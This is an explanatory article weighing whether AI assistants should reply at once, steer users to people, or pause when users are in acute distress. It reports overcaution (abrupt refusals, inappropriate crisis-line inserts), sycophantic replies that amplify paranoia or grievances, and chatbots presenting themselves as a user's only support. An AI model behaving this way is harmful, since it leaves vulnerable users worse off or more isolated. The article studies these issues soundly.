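# AI assistants and acute emotional distress: immediate replies, pauses and deferral

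## Acute distress and the assistant that always answers

Acute distress is a short period in which emotion overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. Panic, rage, grief and craving can all cause it, with or without suicidal thoughts. People in this state have long turned to friends, doctors and telephone volunteers. They can now also turn to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, which reply within seconds at any hour. Companies built these assistants for general use, and there is no settled view of what an assistant should do when a user is in crisis.

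The definition deliberately covers more than suicide. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI assistant in a mental health crisis. They defined such a crisis in much the same way, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning and in some cases involves suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Someone about to send a ruinous message, or to drink after a year sober, may have no thought of dying and still be in acute distress.

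Even suicidal crises lack clear boundaries. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a range from self-injury to relieve emotional pain, without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of death to planning and attempting suicide. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, so an initially correct judgement of risk can become wrong a few messages later.

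### What strong emotion does to judgement

High arousal, the bodily and mental activation that comes with panic, rage or desperation, narrows attention and favours quick action. People fix on the source of their pain and on whatever seems likely to end it. They still know about the sister who would pick up the phone, or the rent due on the first, but these do not come to mind. They also give relief in the next five minutes more weight than consequences next month, so an action they would reject when calm can look like the obvious thing to do.

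In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) review clinical research on how distress affects thinking. Distressed people see more threats and read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves. Their sense of time changes. They find it harder to take in and reflect on new information, jump to conclusions on little evidence, and fall back on habitual actions. Some of this research concerns lasting distress or mental illness, so it is only a reasonable guess that a brief episode of distress has the same effects.

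According to the review, acute distress may make people more likely to accept new information as fact and to act on it as an instruction, especially when it seems to come from an authority. Some users see AI assistants as authorities. Pendse and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier interview study who described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science". If the effect is real, a reply during acute distress could help or harm someone more than the same reply the next day.

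### Two in the morning, before and after chatbots

Ten years ago, a person in acute distress at 2 a.m. could wake a friend or contact a crisis line, where trained people answer by telephone, text or chat. Crisis lines were often open at that hour. The British charity Samaritans has listeners available day and night, and Americans now have the national 988 line. But many people in crisis never contact one. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some do not know the lines exist, and that others stay away because they fear the call will end in an involuntary psychiatric hold.

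A search engine was also available and fast, but it returned a page of links, sometimes with a helpline number at the top. Ajmani and colleagues, summarising earlier research, call such referrals largely ineffective at getting people to use a helpline. Going without help was common. According to a figure cited by Ajmani and colleagues, half of the American adults who need mental health services never receive any treatment. Samaritans reports that more than half a million people in England referred for talking therapy through the National Health Service in 2025 never reached the top of the waiting list.

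So fast replies and night-time opening both existed before AI assistants. An assistant adds replies that address the person's own situation and continue, with the same patience, for as long as the person keeps typing. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast with web search, noting that a chat lets the user add context and correct course. Instant availability means this capacity to answer anyone at any hour, with no queue and no limit on repeat use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes one small exception, a Quiet Hours setting that parents can apply to a linked teenager's account.

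Costa-Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 and found that questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a markedly larger share in the evening and at night. DistilINFO, a trade site, gives the share about emotional wellbeing as 3.3% in the morning and 5.2% at night. Because these are shares of health conversations, part of the rise must come from people asking fewer paperwork and academic questions after office hours. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) also reports that participants who scored higher on a standard depression questionnaire used ChatGPT more late at night, and that 5.7% of their conversations concerned mental health, against 3.1% for the others.

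Most mothers surveyed in *Beyond Judgment* (2026) said they did not use AI for company while up at night with a baby, but a small group did when they felt alone.

### How many people

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

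Those head counts are less certain than they look. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially because detecting something rare produces many false alarms, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test were right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, then among a million people it would find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it would also flag about 10,000 who are well. OpenAI's system can also miss people who only hint at their distress or don't mention it.

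Showing these signs also doesn't necessarily mean that a person is about to act. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The 0.15% is best read as a measure of how often the subject comes up in a serious form, which at this scale is often enough to matter, whatever the exact figure.

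OpenAI has since released figures on how much time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report from October 2026, teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average reveals little about crises, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework all month and for two hours on one terrible night barely changes it.

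Surveys give much larger numbers because their questions are much broader. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. RAND, an American research institute, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. According to Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* (2026), the share who had done so rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November. Around 63% of those who had done so had told no one.

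Stress before an exam would count in the RAND survey, but a panic attack with no suicidal content would not count towards OpenAI's 0.15%. Neither kind of figure shows how many people open an assistant at the height of acute distress.

### Delay of the act and delay of help

Two invented cases show what is at stake.

Ana is 24. Her partner left her two days ago, it is 2 a.m., and she has a strong urge to hurt herself. Her closest friend is asleep across town. She tells an AI assistant that she cannot stand another hour of this. She doesn't say whether she wants to die, or mention that she hurt herself once before, at 17. Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour the strongest predictor of suicide, and note that most AI systems have no access to it.

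Ben is 41 and has no suicidal thoughts. This evening he learned that his manager had blamed him for a failed project and given his promotion to a colleague. He is furious. He asks the assistant to help him write a message to the whole management team, resigning on the spot and accusing the manager of fraud. He wants to send it tonight, and he won't be able to take it back.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* describes an example similar to Ben's from research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude drafts a confrontational message during a difficult patch in a relationship, and the user sends it word for word, which the user might not have done alone. Anthropic found a severe potential for distorting a user's actions in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. That category includes far more than angry messages, so the figure is not a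 count of people in Ben's situation.

Ana and Ben can each face two kinds of delay. Delay of the act is the time between an urge and a harmful or irreversible action, such as Ana hurting herself or Ben pressing send. Delay of help is the time between asking for support and receiving it.

Help and self-harm can be delayed independently. Suppose Ana gets a reply in three seconds and talks with the assistant until 3 a.m. without hurting herself. She got help immediately, and the act was delayed by an hour. If the assistant instead tells her to come back in twenty minutes, her help is delayed by twenty minutes, but the act isn't delayed, because her ability to hurt herself never depended on the assistant.

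The draft Ben wants is a step towards sending the email, so an assistant that holds it back until morning makes him wait a night before acting on the urge, unless he writes the email himself. The assistant can still support him in the meantime by talking with him about his manager for as long as he likes.

If a study shows that people who must wait before acting on an urge often end up not acting, that is a reason to hold Ben's email, but not yet a reason to lock Ana out of a conversation for twenty minutes. That would require separate evidence that talking to the assistant moves her closer to acting, and that she would spend the twenty minutes somewhere safer than in the chat. Both may be true of some people and some assistants. Similarly, proof that fast support calms people would not be a reason to write Ben's accusation quickly.

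Ajmani and colleagues arrive at a similar division from their 53 accounts and 16 interviews with mental health experts. They propose that a responsible AI response makes the user readier to take a positive action, such as contacting another person, while de-escalating any intended negative one, which means lowering the person's arousal and the immediate chance of harm. This is a well-grounded aim, but the study did not test whether such a response reduces harm, and its survey respondents were volunteers who came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group.

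### Three answers in dispute

One answer is to **reply and stay**, which means responding at once and keeping the conversation going for as long as the person wants. The central moral argument for this, as Saltz and Leibowicz put it, is that an assistant that could help someone in crisis but cuts off the conversation and abandons them may be doing harm by that alone. A chat log published by 404 Media, a technology news site, in its reporting on a lawsuit over a man's death shows how far staying can go. After a break-up, the man wrote to ChatGPT that he wanted his girlfriend back, and the reply included "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do." The reply offered availability without any condition or end, though one log cannot show what caused the death.

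Others want the assistant to **reply and direct the user to a person**. Ajmani and colleagues want assistants to help users connect with other people rather than be ends in themselves. A participant in the consultation behind the Partnership on AI primer suggested the "gatekeeper" as a model. Crisis organisations train gatekeepers, who are ordinary members of the public, to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it.

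An assistant can lead someone to help by displaying a phone number, which is easy to build, or through a handover, which connects them to a particular person or service. A handover takes more work to build and sometimes more preparation by the user. In 2026 OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

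The remaining answer is to **slow down or defer**. The product either adds designed friction, meaning a deliberate step, wait or limit, or defers a decision, message or conversation to a stated later time. Mild forms already exist, such as the break reminders ChatGPT shows in long sessions. Samaritans advises people who feel they are becoming dependent on AI for support to consider pausing and exploring other options, but that advice is about a habit and is little help in deciding how an assistant should respond to Ana at 2 a.m.

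Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*, reported for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. This opinion doesn't settle whether an assistant should reply immediately, pause or defer, because that choice depends in large part on facts.

How much a conversation or a pause can help depends on how long the worst of a crisis lasts. If it usually passes within the hour, a conversation that merely fills the hour may be enough, and a short pause before an irreversible step could prevent a great deal of harm. If it lasts for days, neither will do much alone. The value of staying in the conversation also depends on whether talking to an assistant calms people or sustains their grievance, and on how well the model replies to someone at their most distressed. Leading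 Ana to a person assumes that people who answer at night reduce harm, and that an instant reply from software makes her more likely to go on to them. It might instead leave her feeling she no longer needs to. A pause assumes that people wait. Ben may sleep on it, or he may get his email from another app in ten seconds.

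## The case for replying at once

People who favour an immediate reply think that someone in acute distress who asks for help at 2 a.m. and meets an obstacle may not ask again. They disagree about what the assistant should do in the hour after it first replies. Some want it to stay in the conversation for as long as the person keeps writing, while others want it to use that hour to get the person talking to another human being.

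### Why a refusal can do harm

Samaritans says that instant access to a chatbot removes common barriers to support, including stigma, cost, language and the limited availability of services. Its policy briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports the views of a panel of people with lived experience who advise the charity on online safety. Panel members thought chatbots might particularly help people who struggle to talk to humans, or serve as a "better than nothing" option out of hours. Some said that kind, validating phrases can help people calm down.

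"Better than nothing" is a stronger argument than it sounds, because if Ana's real alternative at 2 a.m. is silence, the assistant only has to leave her better off than she would be alone, not match a trained listener. However, Samaritans does not conclude that the assistant should be her support for the night. It insists that AI cannot replace human connection, and the briefing warns that simulated intimacy may make someone wait longer before telling a real person.

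Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that leaving the conversation is itself dangerous, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They note that mental illness often first appears as an acute crisis, during which people turn to others for information and support. Earlier research found that the first people someone confides in affect that person's later functioning and quality of life. A stigmatising response can lead someone to hide an illness and follow treatment less closely. Many people choose a chatbot because it seems private and free of that stigma. If it engages with them and then withdraws when they mention risk, they may take this as the judgement they were trying to avoid.

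Judd and colleagues also argue that withdrawing from the conversation has little clinical support. Asking patients about suicide doesn't put the idea into their heads, and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A review of nearly 50 years of trials found that treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Continued conversation may also help someone get past an impulse. Judd and colleagues therefore count withdrawal as a hazard, alongside reinforcing a delusion or encouraging suicide.

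Much of this reasoning comes from clinics, where the person asking about suicide has training and can act on the answer. Judd and colleagues did find that one open-source model invited further conversation less often as therapists playing clients disclosed more. They say their experiment can't show how this withdrawal would affect a real user, and they leave open when an assistant should disengage.

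Users' own accounts fill part of that gap. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, and most had run into safety messages that disrupted the sense of sanctuary they valued. An 18-year-old said that rejection at a moment of strong emotion felt as if "you lost your last chance to talk to people". A chatbot kept telling a woman with depression to speak to a professional, though she had already rung a local crisis line and it hadn't helped. Another user began to censor himself to avoid the warnings, and an assistant can't respond to a danger the user doesn't mention. But one man who had tried chatbots more than 50 times found them no help when his emotions were most intense, and the case for replying at once depends on chatbots helping at such moments.

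Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed some of them. One professional thought a hopeless person would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The survey ratings were milder. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4, even though the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts that were mostly complaints. Respondents also expected better effects in the long term than in the short term. One man had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, adding that he lived ten minutes from a crisis center. A refusal can hurt badly, but these ratings give little reason to think it usually does lasting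 damage.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for harm caused by the safety measure rather than the original problem. They compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics treat as abandonment. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot and its user have no shared goals, informed consent or professional accountability between them. Even so, a user can feel abandoned. When an assistant declines a request, Ni and Yang want it to explain its limits early, acknowledge the person's feelings, make clear that the limit is not the user's fault, and offer a choice of safe next steps. Their paper is a viewpoint without data, so nobody yet knows whether this approach hurts people less than an ordinary refusal.

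A crisis message can also interrupt a useful therapy exercise. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examines exercises from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory, and reports 274 cases in which models brought up crisis lines or emergency services when doing so was clinically inappropriate. Its findings also count against having assistants comfort people without limit. Three of the models used the phrase "you are safe" in more than a third of their responses, but prolonged exposure avoids such reassurance because patients need to learn that they can survive distress without outside soothing.

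Shutting down conversations about suicide, the crudest form of the problem, has become rarer. Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, tested five AI tools in early 2024. Only 4% of the replies to suicide-related queries contained anything from evidence-based suicide prevention, and the researchers concluded that developers had designed the tools to end such conversations quickly. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help. After a refusal, 14 chatbots offered to keep talking in more than 80% of their replies.

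This evidence covers refusals, canned messages and conversations that end, but not short waits. A ten-minute pause that the assistant announces in advance might or might not feel like abandonment to Ana, so anyone who wants to rule out such a pause needs separate evidence.

### Replying in order to lead to someone else

Ajmani and colleagues also dislike canned referrals, but they want the conversation to lead the user to another person. They treat the decision to open an assistant as help-seeking, a deliberate attempt to deal with a problem. A clinician they interviewed said that therapists never take it for granted that someone has come to them. On this view, Ana has already done something hard by typing her first message, and an assistant that only classifies the message as dangerous wastes a chance to help her.

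They then use the middle stages of the stages-of-change model, which psychologists developed to describe how people give up habits such as smoking. In contemplation, a person accepts that there is a problem but isn't ready to do much about it. In preparation, the person becomes more able to act, for instance by finding out which services exist. People can go back and forth here many times. In action, the person properly engages with human support, such as a session with a professional or an honest talk with a friend.

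Ajmani and colleagues think that people who turn to an AI in a crisis have at least reached the contemplation stage. One clinician told them that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. They therefore define a responsible response as one that both prepares the user for a positive action and de-escalates a negative one. The positive action must be "evidence-based", meaning that research has validated it as a crisis intervention between people, such as using a coping skill, talking to a peer or seeking professional care.

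The definition may explain why a phone number on its own so often fails. "Call a helpline" is an instruction to act, and the person receiving it may still be contemplating. None of the survey respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. Ajmani and colleagues want a "bridge conversation" between contemplating and acting, in which the assistant might help the person think of someone supportive, practise what to say, or work out what makes reaching out hard. Breathing exercises and similar techniques also count as preparation, since they can steady a person enough for the next step.

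One of their interviewees had designed an online quiz for people who weren't ready to get tested for sexually transmitted diseases. Each question taught them something about testing and brought them closer to visiting a clinic. A bridge conversation should work roughly the same way.

Clinical practice gives this view some support. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, a written document that a patient and clinician draw up together, with warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. They also cite research finding that "warm handoffs", in which a provider directly connects a patient with further care, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They leave open whether software can provide a warm handoff.

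The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that readiness turns into action. Nepal and colleagues cite a review which found that programmes encouraging help-seeking improved people's attitudes to getting help but on average didn't change whether they sought it. They also cite research showing that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Timing is also a problem, because psychologists designed the stages for changes that take weeks or months, and Ana would have to get from contemplation to action before morning.

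Ajmani and colleagues used the model to interpret what people told them, and did not test whether moving someone from one stage to the next prevents harm. They accept that a bridge conversation may be the wrong response when someone needs immediate escalation. It may also require an assistant to collect and keep more sensitive information than a refusal would.

### What each version would do for Ana and Ben

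In both versions, the assistant would answer Ana within seconds, take her distress seriously, ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and mention a crisis line. Suppose she replies that she doesn't want to die but does want to hurt herself, and that she won't call anyone.

Under the first version, the assistant accepts this and keeps talking with her about the break-up, whether or not she agrees to call. It checks now and then that she is still safe. The night has gone well if she falls asleep at four without having hurt herself.

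In the second version, the assistant also keeps talking, but it asks what makes calling hard. Ana might say that her friend has work in the morning and that she doesn't want to be a burden. The assistant could suggest that a close friend may well want to be woken for this, help her write a two-line text, and propose the crisis line if her friend doesn't answer. If Ana said she intended to kill herself tonight, there would be no time to prepare gradually, and the assistant should urge her to get emergency help immediately.

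Ben's case is harder for both. Even if the assistant keeps talking with him, he may feel deserted if it won't write his email. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who felt "kind of betrayed" when an AI refused to help during an online conflict, even though they knew it was a machine with safety rules. But the argument from abandonment entitles Ben only to a conversation, so it allows the assistant to hold back the email if it explains why.

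On the second version, sending the email is the negative action to de-escalate, and the positive one might be telling a friend what happened or arranging to speak to an employment lawyer. But Ajmani and colleagues wrote their definition for mental health crises, where people mostly agree on which action is harmful. Ben's manager may have committed fraud, and resigning may be a good decision. One of their respondents used ChatGPT to reason through whether to end a friendship, became sure, and then asked for help writing the message. The definition gives no way to tell whether Ben's email is more like that message or self-harm.

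### Where the two versions part

The main disagreement is whether the conversation can be enough by itself. Some of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed simply went to sleep after talking to the AI. The researchers call this less desirable than a positive action, but still a sign that the danger had eased. Someone who thinks the conversation can be enough would call it a success.

This difference arises partly because the two sides consider different lengths of time. Ajmani and colleagues consider the next crisis as well as this one, and worry that an assistant could become a substitute for people. They want it to notice repeated crisis disclosures and gently encourage wider support. Supporters of the first version can reply that some people have no wider support to return to. A disabled woman told Tang and colleagues that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a full social calendar, and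 would only leave her "more alone and more sad". An assistant that stays in the conversation can also lead someone to seek human support, even if nobody designed it to. A 60-year-old man told Siddals and colleagues that using a chatbot had helped him to seek therapy with a human.

They also disagree about how soon to press for human contact and how hard to press after someone refuses. Current assistants differ widely on this. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user refused every referral, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Claude Opus 5, an older model, answered one first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about the user's safety, which is very close to the first version. Chatbots that dropped the referral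 sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner.

Gemini mostly repeated the referral, so its persistence is not the second version. In the replies that followed a refusal, it asked about the user's safety only 2% of the time. A bridge conversation depends on finding out what keeps the user from seeking help, but across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging outside help asked about that. Several companies have thus built something like the first version, and none of those tested has built the second. Real users may get different treatment, because they explain and soften their refusals as a script cannot, and because consumer apps can add instructions that this test left out. As Nepal and colleagues say, nobody has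 tested which kind of persistence helps people seek support.

### What would change their minds

Supporters of the first version should give it up if long conversations with an assistant left people more agitated, or more likely to hurt themselves, than a brief reply followed by a handover. They should also reconsider if many users would have told someone else had the assistant not been there. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can know from this one case whether she would otherwise have told them. But she did have people close to her, so she wasn't someone for whom the assistant was the only option.

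The most important evidence on the second version would be what happens to users after the bridge conversation. Researchers could randomly assign some users to a bridge conversation and others to ordinary supportive chat. If the first group contacted other people no more often, there would be little reason to build up readiness in this way. If they did contact people more often but came to just as much harm, the case for steering them toward contact would be much weaker. And if pressing for contact led users to close the app or hide how bad things were, supporters of this version would have to recommend pressing later and more gently, which would bring them close to the first version.

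## The case for pauses, limits and deferral

People who want an assistant to slow down can accept that an abrupt refusal hurts, but they worry more about the effects of instant, unlimited answers over a whole night or many nights. They argue that quick relief stops people from learning to bear distress, and that someone at high arousal may act on whatever the assistant writes. They also think that long, agreeable conversations can strengthen a fear or a grievance, and that an assistant that is always available can take the place of other people.

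### Learning to bear distress

People tend to repeat an action that takes away something unpleasant. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, "negative" because something is removed. Someone who feels dread, opens an assistant and feels better within a minute becomes a little more likely to open it next time. They also miss a chance to find out whether the dread would have faded without it.

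Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is the clearest clinical model of this. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to repeat certain acts (compulsions) to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. *Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a Welsh health service self-help guide by Hallam, Wilton and colleagues, describes an invented patient, Robert, who sees a stain on the floor that might be blood and fears he has caught HIV. He washes his hands and asks others for reassurance. His anxiety drops for a while, but asking leaves him less sure whether he saw blood at all. Because nothing bad happens, he concludes that the washing kept him safe, and the guide compares him to a man who waves his hands to keep tigers away where there are none.

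The standard treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. For someone who seeks reassurance, that means asking later, less often or not at all. *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) advises clients to set a timer when they feel the urge to ask, at first for five minutes and then for longer. The Family Institute suggests delays of one minute to a few hours. During the wait, patients can discover that they can bear the doubt and that the disaster they predicted doesn't happen.

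*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI, using the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that such learning needs. How much friction a person meets depends on how fast an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get, and how often the person can get one before the source declines. A relative might answer twice, with some hesitation, and then refuse, whereas an assistant will usually answer the same worry in ten different wordings until one feels right.

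In *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Hepburn interviews the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude, who thinks this also makes the next doubt harder to calm, because only equally immediate reassurance will do. He describes a perfectionist patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends ten to twelve with a chatbot.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one person. "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression, began using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. Over two years, she began asking it what a boyfriend's messages meant, and later whether they would get back together. She felt more confident just after using it but less confident in the long run. Asking it to predict the results of her graduate school applications made her more distressed, yet she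 found it hard to stop. Armstrong says the case can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

The central claim is that reassurance from AI weakens the learning on which exposure treatment depends. Nobody has tested it yet, and Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has shown it. They also say that an environment that never answers is not ideal, and that a person who answered instantly and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot.

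The model also fits some kinds of acute distress better than others. Robert's compulsion is to ask whether he is safe, so delaying help means delaying the compulsive act. Ana's urge is to hurt herself, and she is typing to an assistant instead. A supporter of pauses can reply that if the assistant gets her through every such night, she may never learn that the urge would have passed without it. But exposure therapists usually work up gradually from smaller fears, with the patient's agreement, whereas cutting Ana off two days after a break-up would start her with one of the hardest nights of her year.

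### Judgement at high arousal

Pendse and colleagues think that acute distress may lead people to treat a chatbot's words as instructions. They mention a woman who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she wasn't schizophrenic. Their remedy aims to get people to think before acting on a reply, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for the reply itself.

They call this reflective interpretability. In AI research, interpretability usually means being able to explain a model's output in terms that people understand. Pendse and colleagues doubt that more explanation is enough, since extra detail can make a reply look more authoritative. Their version has three parts:

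- Users can make sense of how the model produced a reply.
- Users know the fixed limits of the support on offer, and what would trigger those limits.
- The product encourages users to reflect on replies and interpret them in ways that serve their long-term well-being.

Some proposals borrow from mental health care. When a conversation first turns to mental health, the assistant could explain what it can and can't do and ask what kind of support the user wants, as therapists do in early sessions. It could invite the user to write an advance directive, which sets out the signs that they are in crisis and what helps them. It could also ask whether its approach is working. Showing how the same conversation might have gone under another kind of therapy would let the user compare two reasonable replies, giving them less reason to take either as an order.

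The directive looks most useful for Ana. While calm, she might have written that her friend would want to be woken, which is easy to forget at 2 a.m. But a directive wouldn't help someone whose first crisis comes before they have written one. Distress also makes it harder to reflect when prompted during a crisis, so a single short question would probably work better than a screen of explanation.

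Pendse and colleagues have not tested these designs on people in crisis. They warn that extra steps could put users off and that asking about close friends could make people feel watched, so in the longer version of their paper they ask for "lightweight and opt-in" mechanisms.

### Conversations that escalate

A friend who has heard about Ben's manager three times will eventually change the subject or ask what he plans to do about it. An assistant can respond as attentively the tenth time as the first. If it also agrees with him each time, he may end the night angrier and more certain than when he started.

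Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports on a study of 17 cases in which people developed psychotic thinking while using chatbots. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who led the study, says that chatbots often mirror and build on a user's beliefs with little or no disagreement. Letters to Strangers' *the risks of relying on AI for emotional support*, an advocacy guide, describes simulations by Dohnány and colleagues in which a simulated user's paranoid messages made a chatbot's replies more paranoid, and those replies then made the simulated user more paranoid.

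A larger simulation study also found that chatbots can reinforce harmful psychological patterns. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), the researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, using profiles that included depression, mania and OCD. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, so the study provides little evidence about conversations that go on for hours.

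Most of the evidence about long use comes from users' own complaints. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. One of the three main patterns was an endless loop of questions and answers. Posts like these show that such loops exist, but not how common they are.

Much of this research concerns delusions and anxiety, whereas Ben is furious about something that may well have happened, so applying it to him is a guess, though a sensible one. If the assistant's agreement causes most of the harm, a company could train its model to question Ben's account, and he might then talk for hours without getting angrier. A time limit makes more sense if retelling the story is harmful even when the assistant pushes back. Aboujaoude would like developers to try both remedies, by making assistants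 less agreeable in general and adding some friction when a conversation becomes repetitive.

### When a friend goes to bed

On this argument, the limits of human support are useful because they push people to build up several sources of it. If Ana had woken her friend, the friend would eventually have needed to sleep, and Ana might then have called someone else or arranged to see a doctor in the morning. An assistant doesn't need to sleep, so someone using one never has to look elsewhere for that reason.

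Letters to Strangers calls this the problem of "unconditional availability". Friendships involve give and take, and a person who gets used to receiving support without giving any may start to find other people tiring. Kelly Ziemer, a psychotherapist quoted in Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*, worries that people who process their emotions mainly with a chatbot will avoid learning how to have difficult conversations. Armstrong writes that because Hailey used ChatGPT in place of friends, family or a therapist, there was "no stopping point". The people close to her might have noticed that the constant reassurance was making her worse, or at least grown tired of giving it.

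*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) gives examples from 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI. One person said that without ChatGPT they would be asking their parents all the time. Another thought their friends believed they had recovered because the questions had stopped, but the questions were now going to ChatGPT. This spared the friends the questions, but it also hid from them the main sign that something was wrong.

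These posts suggest that a chatbot can replace the people someone used to ask. They don't show that taking the chatbot away would send the person back to them or to anyone new. The closest evidence comes from the Reddit users described by UBC News. Among those who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, building relationships offline did the most to reduce dependence. But those relationships came first and reduced the chatbot use. A limit starts by reducing chatbot use, and it can widen someone's support only if there are other people to turn to. If Ana has one close friend and nobody else, she may just be awake and alone after that friend goes to bed.

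### The moderate form and the strong form

The moderate version of this view is that the assistant should reply at once and then help the person wait. The strong version is that it should withhold replies or end the conversation.

Most people who make these arguments hold something like the moderate form. Aboujaoude asks for "gentle prompts" when an exchange becomes repetitive, and Pendse and colleagues want users to opt in. Barkhuff goes further, suggesting that assistants might stop answering repeated questions or pause interactions that have lasted for hours. The first of these already happens occasionally; one of the posters said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance altogether.

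*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) gives a clinical reason to prefer the moderate form. Therapists have usually told patients to stop asking for reassurance and told families to withhold it or ignore the requests. But withholding it can set off strong reactions in patients and distress their families. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare it to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They suggest that patients learn to ask for support instead. In their terms, people seeking reassurance want to feel more certain that they are safe, while those seeking support want help coping with distress. An assistant could likewise decline to confirm for the sixth time that a door is locked, while still helping with the fear.

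Zaboski and colleagues propose stricter limits that patient and clinician set together. A patient might begin by asking the AI one question with no follow-up, then make small decisions before consulting it, and later make them without it. Patients could also instruct the assistant to refuse reassurance. These limits resemble the ones therapists and patients agree on for calls between sessions in dialectical behaviour therapy, and differ from limits a company imposes on someone it doesn't know. However, a distressed patient can easily get around them by opening a new session without the instructions, or by turning to a search engine or a relative.

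In the moderate form, the assistant answers Ana and asks about suicide as quickly as advocates of an immediate reply would want. It then asks her to put off hurting herself for fifteen minutes and stays with her while she waits. It might guide her through urge surfing, watching an urge rise and fall without acting on it or fighting it. If she keeps asking whether her partner will come back, it tells her that it can't know and returns to how she is coping. In the strong form, the assistant tells her after an hour that it will stop for the night, gives her a crisis line number and leaves her to call it, wake her friend or find that the urge fades.

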